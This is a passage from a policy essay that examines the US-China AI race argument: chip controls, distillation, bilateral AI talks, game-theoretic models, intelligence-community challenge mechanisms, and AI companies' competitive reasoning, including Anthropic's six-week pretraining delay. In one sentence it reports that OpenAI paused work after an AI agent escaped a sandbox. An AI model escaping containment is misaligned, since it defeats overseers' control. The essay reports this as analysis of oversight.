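Graylin argues that denying China chips does not work, because the gap narrowed while the United States was tightening its controls. But the controls had a large loophole, because Chinese companies could rent restricted chips in other countries' data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule to close it. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took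 effect on 19 November and requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. It also requires licences for exports of such chips to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on. Controls with these weaknesses failed to preserve a long lead, but tighter ones might do better.

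Controls may also encourage China to develop its own chips, an objection that Graylin and Ding both raise. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, concluded that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips. Beijing's restrictions on the H200 make his argument less convincing, since China is trying to replace American chips even when it is allowed to buy them. Years of controls may have taught Beijing not to depend on American suppliers, and relaxing the controls now might not change that.

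The United States may also be helping its rivals through distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026), three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, on 8 September 2026 of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), quotes an unnamed American official who said Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

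Graylin had made a similar defence before the accusation. He says that most or all AI companies distil each other's models, that researchers in China publish more than 40 per cent of the world's AI papers, and that about half of the world's AI researchers were born and educated there. These figures show that Chinese companies can do original work, but they don't measure how much those companies copied. Americans build on Chinese work too. The coding company Cursor presented a modified version of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as its own model. But Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5 for others to use, whereas the leading American models are closed.

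The danger of an American pause depends partly on how important distillation is. Suppose American models are three months ahead and the United States stops improving them for six months.

| Share of Chinese progress that depends on new American models | Chinese progress in six months | Position after the pause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months' worth | China is 3 months ahead |
| Half | 3 months' worth | Level |
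| All | None | The US is still 3 months ahead |

Officials who call distillation the main reason for China's progress therefore weaken the case against a pause, probably without meaning to. The table assumes that Chinese developers would not find other ways to improve once they had nothing new to copy, though they probably would, at least in part.

The premise that the United States can stay a few months ahead is "correct with some caveats", but the premise that it can keep a lead of one to two years is "unsupported or questionable". The new chip rule should provide better evidence. If the gap on tests that developers have not seen in advance grows to more than six months by the end of 2027, a long lead will look more realistic. If a Chinese company matches the best American model using Chinese chips and little distillation, even the shorter lead will be in doubt.

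### Restraint

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of trade talks in New York, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). Their leaders then met in Washington. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts their statements on AI that day. Trump wrote that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is" and that China agreed. A few hours later, Xi Jinping stood beside him and called for AI's development to remain "always under human control".

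At the summit, the United States and China agreed to keep talking and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what kind of incident would count. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of mid-November, the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

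Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Afterwards he announced that the leaders had agreed that a human must be involved before either country launches a major military operation. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they also agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but the phrase is too vague to show what they committed to.

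Each country can verify only a small part of this.

| Result of the talks | What the other side can verify |
|---|---|
| A continuing dialogue on risks and benefits | Whether officials turn up |
| A channel for reporting incidents | Whether the channel works, but not whether a government is keeping an incident quiet |
| An expected exchange of testing practices | What the guidance recommends, but not whether companies follow it |
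| Human involvement in major military operations | Very little, since outsiders can't tell careful judgement from someone approving a machine's plan in seconds |

The dialogue also includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Supporters of the race argument can reasonably say that a verified pause is a very long way off if this is all two leaders achieved in two meetings.

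But the fact that a president doesn't want restraint doesn't show that it is impossible. The talks also moved quickly, since in the spring of 2026 the two governments were still considering whether to hold official discussions on AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the September summit brought no major breakthroughs, but that some experts thought the new working groups could keep problems from escalating.

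AI companies have also weakened the premise. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the UN Security Council in September that his company had slowed its own development before and would do so again. At the same meeting Amodei, who had called a pause infeasible, proposed that countries start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build systems to verify each other's commitments. Such a ban is much easier to accept than a pause, but it may be harder to verify. A small team could misuse an existing model in secret, while the largest training runs need enormous data centres that are difficult to hide. Inspectors would still have to find out what the data centres were being used for, and a limit on computing power would become less effective as developers learned to get the same results with less of it.

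Verification does not have to be perfect, as long as it works faster than cheating. Suppose that inspectors visit every three months, and that each visit has an independent 50 per cent chance of exposing a secret project. If the cheat needs nine months to gain a useful lead, three visits will expose it in time with a probability of

1 − 0.5³ ≈ 88 per cent.

If it needs only three months, the chance falls to 50 per cent. A country that is well ahead can therefore take more risk on an agreement, because a cheat would need longer to overtake it. This is a good reason to want a lead and to use it for negotiating rather than racing.

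The premise that restraint is impossible is "unsupported or questionable". So is the belief that an agreement would hold, because nobody has tried one. In a small trial, each country could open one large data centre to the other's inspectors, who would try to distinguish a banned training run from ordinary use without learning trade secrets. If they repeatedly failed, the premise that restraint is impossible would deserve a higher rating. A simpler sign that restraint could last would be either government using the incident channel to report something embarrassing that the other would not have discovered.

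### How racing could create the rival it fears

Some critics think the race argument could be self-fulfilling. If the United States announces a race, Chinese officials who want to move faster have a better case, and their success then seems to confirm that China was racing all along. In the summer of 2025, the White House released an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for "global dominance". Transformer reports that Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, heard a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai that summer say the plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

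One remark is weak evidence. China also set its goal of becoming a world leader in AI before most American talk of a race, which began partly in response to that goal. American policy cannot have created the goal, but it could still affect how much risk China takes to achieve it.

Graylin uses game theory to explain how two countries could end up in a race that neither wants. He argues that Washington treats the competition as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. He thinks it is closer to a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each therefore prefers to cooperate only if confident that the other will. The table gives invented payoffs for the United States in a stag hunt. China's are the same with the roles reversed.

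| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The US holds back | 4 | 0 |
| The US races | 3 | 2 |

If *p* is the chance that China holds back, the United States can expect 4*p* from holding back and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = *p* + 2 from racing. Holding back is better when

4*p* > *p* + 2, or *p* > 2/3.

Suppose both countries start out 80 per cent confident in each other and hold back. If an American speech then lowers Beijing's confidence to 60 per cent, China races. The United States sees this and races too, and both get 2 instead of 4. Inspections or a well-run incident channel could help prevent this by raising confidence, even if they did not directly limit anything.

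This argument depends heavily on the payoff of 3 for racing alone in the table. If that payoff were 5, the United States would do better by racing at any value of *p*, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. A value of 5 would make sense if the winner gained a lasting advantage and could control its AI. Someone who accepts both premises will not find the stag hunt convincing.

Graylin also argues that cooperation is in both countries' interest because they will keep dealing with each other, so each can punish the other for cheating. This argument holds only if a country that loses one round can still retaliate in the next. Graylin doubts that AGI would give anyone a permanent advantage, so his position is consistent, but it will persuade only people who share that doubt.

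A standard key assumptions check can miss this problem because it tests whether a premise is true, not whether acting on it would make it true. Officials could add the second test. In RAND's assumption-based planning terms, racing is a shaping action that pushes one of the plan's own assumptions in the wrong direction.

### Checking the opposite story

Critics of the race argument offer their own account of China's aims. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". They argued that most of its influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, that its leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and that the real race was between American companies. They concluded that the United States should act on China's interest in cooperating on AI risks.

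Anyone who relies on this story to argue that the United States can safely slow down needs at least five premises.

| Premise | Weakness | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Public plans show what China's leaders want | A secret programme would not appear in them | Correct with some caveats |
| China would need a central state project to race | The United States has no such project either | Questionable |
| Chinese companies spend less because they care less about AGI | They also have fewer chips and less capital | Questionable |
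| What leaders and advisers thought in 2025 is still what they think | AI has advanced a great deal since then | Questionable |
| China would not race if the United States slowed down | Nobody has seen China with a clear chance to lead | Unsupported |

Public plans should get the best rating because thousands of officials take their work from them, so a government that filled them with false priorities would seriously misdirect its own staff. But the plans are much weaker evidence of what leaders would do in a situation they don't cover.

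The premise about a central project is weaker than it looks. Transformer calls centralised computing power a necessary condition for a serious state-led effort, and that may be right. But private companies are leading the American effort with their own data centres, so by this test the United States is not racing either.

Low spending is also ambiguous. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' focus on other kinds of progress to both the constraints they face and Beijing's policy. If the constraints matter more, Chinese companies might change direction as soon as they have enough good chips.

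The critics are right that the race story benefits the people who tell it. OpenAI has used it to ask for faster data centre construction and looser copyright rules. According to Transformer, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and one official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. But a claim that benefits a company can still be true, and the critics also have a view to defend. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the research behind much of Transformer's article, so that article and the piece in The Wire China should together count as roughly one opinion.

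The story's most dangerous weakness is that China's abilities can change faster than its declared aims. By Graylin's figures, the gap between American and Chinese models shrank by most of a year in much less time than a five-year plan lasts. He also says that neither government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before January 2025. A Chinese company could come close to AGI while competing for ordinary customers, and Beijing could then decide within weeks to take over the work. Analysts reading the official plans would have had no warning. Israel made a similar mistake before October 2023 by relying too heavily on its view of what Hamas wanted.

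People use this story to support both talks about accidents and testing and a long American pause without an agreement, but the pause depends on it more. Talks make sense whether or not China is racing, and an incident channel may be even more useful between countries that are racing. The pause is a much bigger gamble because it would be safe only if China held back when it had a real chance to take the lead, and published plans can't show what its leaders would do then.

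## Testing race assumptions inside governments

A government can test the race argument with evidence that outside critics never see, such as intercepted messages and unpublished tests of AI models. But it also employs the people whose judgements it would be testing. The United States faced this difficulty after the October 1973 war, when it tried to create a permanent challenge mechanism.

### The mechanism of 1974

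William Colby, the CIA's director, told his staff to keep "managerial fiat" and pressure for consensus from suppressing serious disagreements. He wanted a regular system that included devil's advocates and games. An early staff memo predicted, roughly correctly, that everyone would want a challenge mechanism but would disagree about the details.

The staff tried the idea while studying it. In January 1974 General Daniel Graham, Colby's deputy for the wider intelligence community and later a member of Team B, had one of his officers play devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts. Graham thought the role would be most useful for estimates that had "passed unanimously year after year". An annex could set out the opposing case, clearly labelled as artificial.

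The staff's proposal, finished that November, relied mainly on interviews with managers who would have to work with the mechanism. Some managers argued that a devil's advocate would take increasingly extreme positions because everyone knew he was playing a role. Others pointed out that many papers were due too soon for a formal challenge. George Carver, who led the senior officers responsible for national estimates, thought a rival assessment would confuse policymakers. In a memo titled "Devilish Advocacy", he added that majorities are sometimes wrong but it is rash to assume they always are.

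The options ranged from an occasional challenger to a panel of three or four distinguished people to a new office as large as Carver's. The managers preferred the options least likely to have a real effect, which isn't surprising, since the staff were asking them how much criticism they wanted. Their objections were still reasonable, and later experiments on assigned dissent supported their objection about artificiality.

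In February 1975 Graham's successor, General Samuel Wilson, sent Colby a compromise. A senior officer would act as devil's advocate on papers that were unusually important to American interests, clearly controversial, or likely to do serious harm if wrong. No known record shows that Colby decided on the plan, and President Ford dismissed him that November. The plan seems to have lapsed because the managers insisted they could encourage dissent without it and nobody above them ordered them to adopt it. The race argument would meet all three of Wilson's conditions.

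### Two claims about Manhattan Projects

In 2017, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. When officials asked for his source, he replied, "I've heard things", according to Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*. American agencies found no evidence of such a programme, according to an investigation by The New Yorker recounted in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026).

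The officials asked where the premise came from, as a key assumptions check requires. But their finding seems to have become public only in 2026, so it could not inform the debate before then. The lack of a Chinese programme in 2017, when few governments took AGI seriously, is also weak evidence about what China is doing now.

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made an American AGI project its top recommendation. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The commission's 793-page report mentions AGI only a handful of times, each time when recommending that the United States race to build it. Its evidence mainly concerns China's wish to lead the world in AI and to protect its industry from American restrictions. Critics pointed out that neither amounts to a race to AGI, and that the commission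 had no plan for controlling AGI if the project succeeded.

The report also contains basic mistakes about AI. It refers to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and calls OpenAI a model. Readers who worry about AGI replied that these mistakes don't matter, because nobody needs to know product names to see that AGI would be important. That is fair, but the commission's definition of AGI is a more serious problem. It describes systems that are "as good as or better than" people in every domain and would also surpass the sharpest minds at every task. Matching people and surpassing the best of them are different goals, and China might be pursuing one without the other.

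The commission may have had secret evidence that it could not publish, but it could still have told readers that such evidence existed and how confident it was. Helberg's position is another reason for an independent check. Transformer describes him as an under secretary of state and an adviser to the head of Palantir, a company that supplies AI to armed forces.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) draws on a year of research into how a national project to build superintelligence could succeed or fail, and on interviews with over 100 specialists, including special forces operators and intelligence professionals. This is close to red-teaming the plan. But a project can be secure and well run even if the reason for starting it was mistaken, so someone also has to test the claim that China would otherwise build superintelligence first.

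### Who could run a test now

The National Intelligence Council is the obvious body to examine China's aims because its estimates combine the views of all the American intelligence agencies, but it has lost many of the people it would need.

In April 2025 the National Intelligence Council judged that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the criminal gang Tren de Aragua. President Trump had relied on the opposite claim to deport alleged gang members. Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, dismissed the council's acting chair, Mike Collins, and his deputy, and moved the council to her headquarters. Her stated aim was to prevent the "politicization of intelligence", according to HSToday's *Gabbard Fires ‘Deep State’ Heads of National Intelligence Council*.

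By June 2026 about 20 more people had left the council or lost their places on it, including senior officers responsible for analysis of Russia, China and Europe, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New acting intel czar Bill Pulte starts trimming staff as Trump urged* (2026). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which houses the council, lost about 200 people between 1 June and late July, according to the same newspaper's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026). Mike Casey, who used to run ODNI's counterintelligence office, told KRDO, "They haven't really rethought the things it does, they've just fired people."

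*Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, who became director in August, wants to return the office to its "traditional" functions. *Trump official quietly begging employees back after brutal firings* (Lynch, 2026) cites an NBC News report that the office now has fewer than 1,000 employees, down from slightly more than 2,000 in January 2025. Clayton is asking some people to return, so far mainly officers on loan whom his predecessors had sent back to their own agencies. The council relied heavily on such officers and may get some of them back. A smaller office could still run a good test, perhaps with only a dozen people, but some of them would have to know China well.

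The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment is better suited to judging how long an advantage in AI would last. It compares American military prospects with those of other countries, often 20 to 30 years ahead. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a think tank, credits it with anticipating China's military challenge by several decades, and says it did this with only about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million.

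On 13 March 2025 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Office of Net Assessment closed and its staff reassigned, as Breaking Defense's *Hegseth orders disestablishing of Office of Net Assessment* (2025) reports. In a statement reprinted by Small Wars Journal (2025), the Pentagon promised a plan to rebuild the office in line with the department's strategic priorities. According to the encyclopedia article *Office of Net Assessment*, the department later restored it with a smaller budget. Its staff may now be more reluctant to contradict the defense secretary because he has already closed the office once.

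The CIA's Red Cell has a suitable mandate, but too little is public about its present size and work for outsiders to judge its condition. The Defense Intelligence Agency also created a devil's advocate post after the September 2001 attacks.

Congress can appoint outsiders who do not work for the president, as it did with the Rumsfeld Commission. But congressional bodies often have a position already. In November 2026 the *Joint Investigation Report* from the House Select Committee on China accused China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its AI models. The accusation may be right, but the committee would struggle to persuade anyone that it was a neutral judge of China's aims. Commissioners can also have commercial interests. Transformer describes an earlier commission on AI, led by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, as "stacked with industry insiders". In 2021 the commission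 recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending.

Other governments have some of what such a test would need. Britain's defence ministry runs red-team exercises and its AI Security Institute tests advanced models, so a joint British team could examine the American race argument without having to defend it. However, Britain shares a great deal of intelligence with the United States, so the two might agree only because they relied on the same reports. Dutch military intelligence has used a devil's advocate since at least 2008, and Israel's devil's advocate office is much older. None of these bodies appears to have published a test of the race argument.

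### A design for the test

A test could take twelve weeks. Team B also had twelve weeks and found that too short, but it was trying to describe all of Soviet strategy, whereas this team would examine one claim.

| When | Step |
|---|---|
| Before the start | The decision-maker chooses the claim, gives it a probability, and writes down what would change that probability |
| Week 1 | Each team member records an estimate without seeing anyone else's |
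| Weeks 2 to 11 | The team examines the evidence and builds the best case on each side |
| Week 12 | The team delivers its report, with each member's probability and a set of dated forecasts |
| Week 16 | The decision-maker replies in writing |
| Every six months | Reviewers from outside the team score the forecasts that have closed |

The person who will act on the claim should order the test. For a national AGI project, that is the president. Colby's mechanism failed partly because nobody with authority ordered it. The experts who smuggled weapons past airport screeners reported to a regulator that did little about their findings. Congress could require the test by law, but the 2004 intelligence act requires alternative analysis only "as appropriate", so a new law would have to specify the claim and the deadline. If the president refused to cooperate, Congress could appoint its own commission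 and ask it a question that allowed for error in both directions.

A claim being tested has to be specific enough to challenge. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) has a section on AI but mainly covers threats in the next year. The race argument depends on what China would do over several years, especially if the United States slowed down. A better claim to test would be that China would not restrain its own developers if the United States capped the largest American training runs for six months.

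A team testing the race argument needs the original intelligence reports as well as finished summaries. Israel's devil's advocates reportedly had to rely on the summaries. In the late 1950s, American politicians and defence officials warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. New intelligence showed that the Soviets had only four intercontinental missiles when the United States had dozens. Critics outside government could have doubted the gap, but they could not have counted the missiles without access to such intelligence.

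It also needs technical evidence from American companies, including tests of unreleased models. Without that evidence, it could judge what China wants but not whether the United States could control what it is racing to build. In June 2026 ODNI listed an Office of Economic Security and Emerging Technologies, which might be able to collect this evidence if it has survived the cuts.

China specialists and AI researchers should work on the same team, because some of the evidence makes sense only to people who understand both subjects. Several prominent Chinese scientists believe that AGI will require a body that can interact with the physical world. Transformer names Zhu Songchun, who leads a Beijing institute for AGI, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award. An analyst looking for enormous data centres might therefore miss an AGI project in a robotics programme. An analyst could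 also mistake a robotics programme for an AGI project, because most robotics programmes have nothing to do with AGI.

Technical specialists should also be able to record their own conclusions. In 2002 the Energy Department's experts were right about Iraq's aluminium tubes, but the CIA's view prevailed in that year's National Intelligence Estimate. A team that publishes only a common position could leave out a correct dissent like theirs.

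The team should include sincere supporters and opponents of the race argument, and the government may already employ some. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", and although he may be mistaken about that, his disagreement would be sincere.

The dismissals at the National Intelligence Council give analysts a reason to avoid unwelcome conclusions. Gabbard said she was removing biased officials. A rule against punishing dissent would not be enough, because a director can always give another reason for a dismissal. To protect team members' careers, the law could give them fixed terms and require the director to justify any early removal to the congressional intelligence committees.

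It should also cover officers on loan. In June 2026 the acting director, Bill Pulte, sent several dozen of them back to their home agencies, which ended their work at ODNI without firing anyone. Their home agencies should have to guarantee them a job of the same rank when they return, and someone with no stake in the official assessment should write their performance reviews.

The decision-maker should answer each main objection in writing, saying whether she accepts it and what evidence would change her mind. Devil's advocacy may have done well in the 1986 experiment partly because people had to respond to their critics.

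A recent case shows what can happen when no reply is required. Griffin recounts in *Estimating the estimators* that a National Intelligence Council report judged that even a large American assault was unlikely to remove Iran's military and clerical establishment. After the attack on Iran, the administration declined to say whether anyone had briefed Trump on the report beforehand. He may have read it and had good reasons to go ahead, but nobody outside the administration can tell. A required reply creates a record that the president received the advice, without obliging him to follow it.

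The team's forecasts, like Team B's figure for Soviet bombers, need numbers and dates that someone can check later. Helberg's statement that China was racing had no probability or date, so almost nothing could have proved it wrong. A government team can ask better questions than outside forecasters because it can use secret evidence to settle them. For example, it could forecast whether American agencies will find by the end of 2027 that Beijing has ordered its AI companies to pool their computing power.

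The reviewers should have had no part in the forecasts or the policy. They should also score the original official assessment, because a team that got four out of ten questions wrong may still have done better than the assessment it challenged.

### Secrecy, delay and political misuse

Officials may object that a serious test would expose intelligence sources. It could also reveal American doubts to Beijing, which might then expect to gain by waiting. These are good reasons to keep the evidence and perhaps the findings secret, but not to hide who was on the team, how the government chose them, or what question they had to answer. The public heard about Team B's findings years before it could read how the CIA had chosen the members. The government could publish these details about a new team before the work begins and give the sealed forecasts to the intelligence committees, so that nobody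 could rewrite them later.

China specialists who can't get a clearance could write a separate assessment from public sources. If they disagreed with the cleared team, the decision-maker could ask whether secret evidence explained the difference.

Most of the work can go on during the twelve-week test. Companies can keep developing AI while the team examines whether the government should start a national project, and officials can draw up plans without signing the largest contracts. This matters because advocates of racing will say that the country can't risk a delay, and a twelve-week pause could use up the whole American lead if it is only two or three months.

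If a test does hold up a decision, its cost depends on what is at stake. Suppose the project would waste $100 billion if its main premise is false, and the test has a 10 per cent chance of revealing this in time. Leaving aside the risk that it wrongly stops a good project, the test is worth

0.1 × $100 billion = $10 billion,

so it makes sense unless the delay would cost more than that. In an emergency the team could report in two weeks and give wider ranges. Even the hurried Iraq estimate of 2002 left enough time for that.

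The risk of political misuse is harder to reduce. The Washington Times (2026) reports that critics in both parties think a director of national intelligence can pressure analysts to suit the White House, partly because the director controls the president's daily briefing. Just Security's *The Acting DNI and the Intelligence Office Trump Wants* suggests the office may now have a more political function than advising the president. A challenge team could become another way to apply political pressure. A president who dislikes an estimate could order repeated challenges until a team gave him the answer he wanted, and each would look like a commitment to open debate.

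He could also release only the parts that help him. In July 2026 the administration cited documents from the National Intelligence Council to argue that China had interfered in the 2020 election. The Associated Press examined the documents and concluded that they showed the opposite, according to Griffin. Journalists could check the claim because the administration had released enough of the record. The law should require any public account of a test to include the dissenting estimates and the decision-maker's reply, with only the sources removed.

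Choosing the claims by a fixed rule would also help. Wilson's three conditions from 1975 are a good start, provided that someone other than the president decides when a judgement meets them. The intelligence committees could decide if both parties had to agree, although they might then agree on very few judgements. Whoever tests the claim that China would race should also test the claim that it would hold back, using the same evidence and scoring dates, because an American pause could depend on the second claim as heavily as a race depends on the first.

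## Testing race assumptions inside AI companies

In AI companies' own version of the race argument, a company must stay among the developers of the most capable models because a less careful rival would otherwise lead. People often shorten this to "better us than them". A government team testing claims about China would leave most of this argument untested, because the rival is usually another American company.

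### "Better us than them"

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers", while building it too fast would be reckless. His November essay adds an argument he calls the Race to the Top, in which a careful company that succeeds commercially pushes others to copy it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

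Amodei denies that this means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". But he admits that the method works better for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is therefore racing to superintelligence to set an example, and that it could also set one from second place. Amodei concedes in a footnote that setting an example from second place would work to some extent. His argument therefore supports staying near the front more than it supports leading.

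OpenAI's version, *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, puts more weight on shared rules. Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI". They also propose that leading developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit.

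The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and basing the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that cautious companies would fall behind without shared rules. The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

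China matters less to this belief than Amodei's wording suggests. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, he writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic stopped for six months, another American company would probably still be ahead of China. Fear that China will get there first is a reason for the American companies not to all stop together, but a company that refuses to slow down alone needs a different reason, such as being more careful than whichever company would take its place.

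RogerDearnaley, who commented on the post, puts numbers on that reason. Suppose things have an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly, and a 60 per cent chance if anyone else does. Stopping alone then looks like a bad bet. But staying in the race doesn't guarantee winning it. If Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of being first, the chance of a good outcome is

(1/3 × 80) + (2/3 × 60) ≈ 67 per cent,

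so staying adds about 7 points, not 20. If Anthropic's departure gave the others enough extra time to raise their 60 per cent to 67, staying would add nothing. On the other hand, staying is worth more if Anthropic's example makes its rivals more careful. Every company can also believe that it is the most careful, but at most one of them is right.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei said that Anthropic held back its first Claude model for about six months, partly to avoid starting a race, and that the delay hurt the company commercially. The race began anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which supports the view that one company can't stop the others by holding back. But Anthropic later became one of the leading developers, so the delay did not leave it behind permanently. A six-month delay would probably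 set a company back further now, because AI is improving faster.

### What outside reviewers examine

Outside reviewers already examine AI companies' models and safety claims, as METR did with Anthropic's report on sabotage. In September 2026 Anthropic went further and committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly an employee's access who verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its models and training methods. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. In a line that Ball quotes, he explained the need for them by admitting that in Anthropic's own risk reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

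The evaluators' list does not include competitive strategy, so they could find that Anthropic had kept every safety promise even if its main reason for building the model was wrong.

There is no public example of a leading AI company commissioning a formal challenge to its competitive strategy. The nearest thing is an unsolicited critique by CA23 (2026). *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* argues that Anthropic's "revealed strategy" is to race to the most capable AI it can control, pause to use its lead for alignment research, and then gamble on a decisive act. It also gives arguments on Anthropic's side, such as the political influence that commercial success brings. But CA23 had to infer the strategy from the company's behaviour, and Amodei describes it very differently, so a formal challenge would first have to establish what the strategy is.

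State laws don't fill the gap. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to disclose how they use outside assessors. New York's RAISE Act will also require published safety frameworks when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

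These laws concern safety, so they cover a company's strategy mainly where it is part of the company's safety framework. OpenAI made it part of its framework in April 2025, when it reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. An auditor could reasonably ask how OpenAI would establish that a rival had done so, but would not have to ask whether OpenAI needs to be at the frontier.

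### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Lotz reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

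Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though they think their model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic delayed a training run but did not stop its research, so its staff can keep finding better methods and use them in January. Amodei could still be right that the delay is commercially substantial, because a product that arrives six weeks late can lose customers even if the underlying technology is barely delayed.

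The estimate tests the premise that delaying a training run gives the world more time before AI becomes dangerous. By this measure, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only three days. The estimate also weakens the objection that slowing down would reduce the American lead over China, because three days can't reduce it much.

It doesn't test other premises, such as whether Anthropic will lose ground to American rivals, whether any of them will follow its example, or whether the next model will be better aligned. It also doesn't count the benefit of better security, which could be worth far more than three days because someone who stole the weights could get the result of months of work at once.

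As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones. The AI Futures Project expects this to have more effect than a six-week delay because it applies to every new model. If the company kept up the practice throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, the project predicts, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would postpone these milestones by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively.

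Another LessWrong commenter, Archimedes, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't tell, but a reviewer with the company's training schedule from before the decision probably could.

OpenAI has useful records too. It paused training after the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, an enclosed test environment. OpenAI says this pause came "at a real competitive cost", but a figure would be more useful. Internal records of both pauses may be the best evidence on whether a company that slows down falls behind its competitors.

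### Shares, recruits and resignations

Anthropic announced its delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading, so having shareholders doesn't make slowing down impossible. But it would be much harder for the company to publish a finding that it doesn't need to stay at the frontier, because investors bought the shares expecting growth. Employees who own shares would also lose money if the price fell. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh its mission against profit but doesn't require them to slow down.

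Recruitment may make the belief harder to question. Amodei says many people joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice it was known for. They probably arrived thinking Anthropic was more careful than its rivals, which is the premise that most needs testing.

These employees can be critical, though. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reports that over 1,000 AI workers petitioned the US government for regulation. Anthropic said in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that many of its employees and some senior leaders had signed a letter calling for more coordination on pacing.

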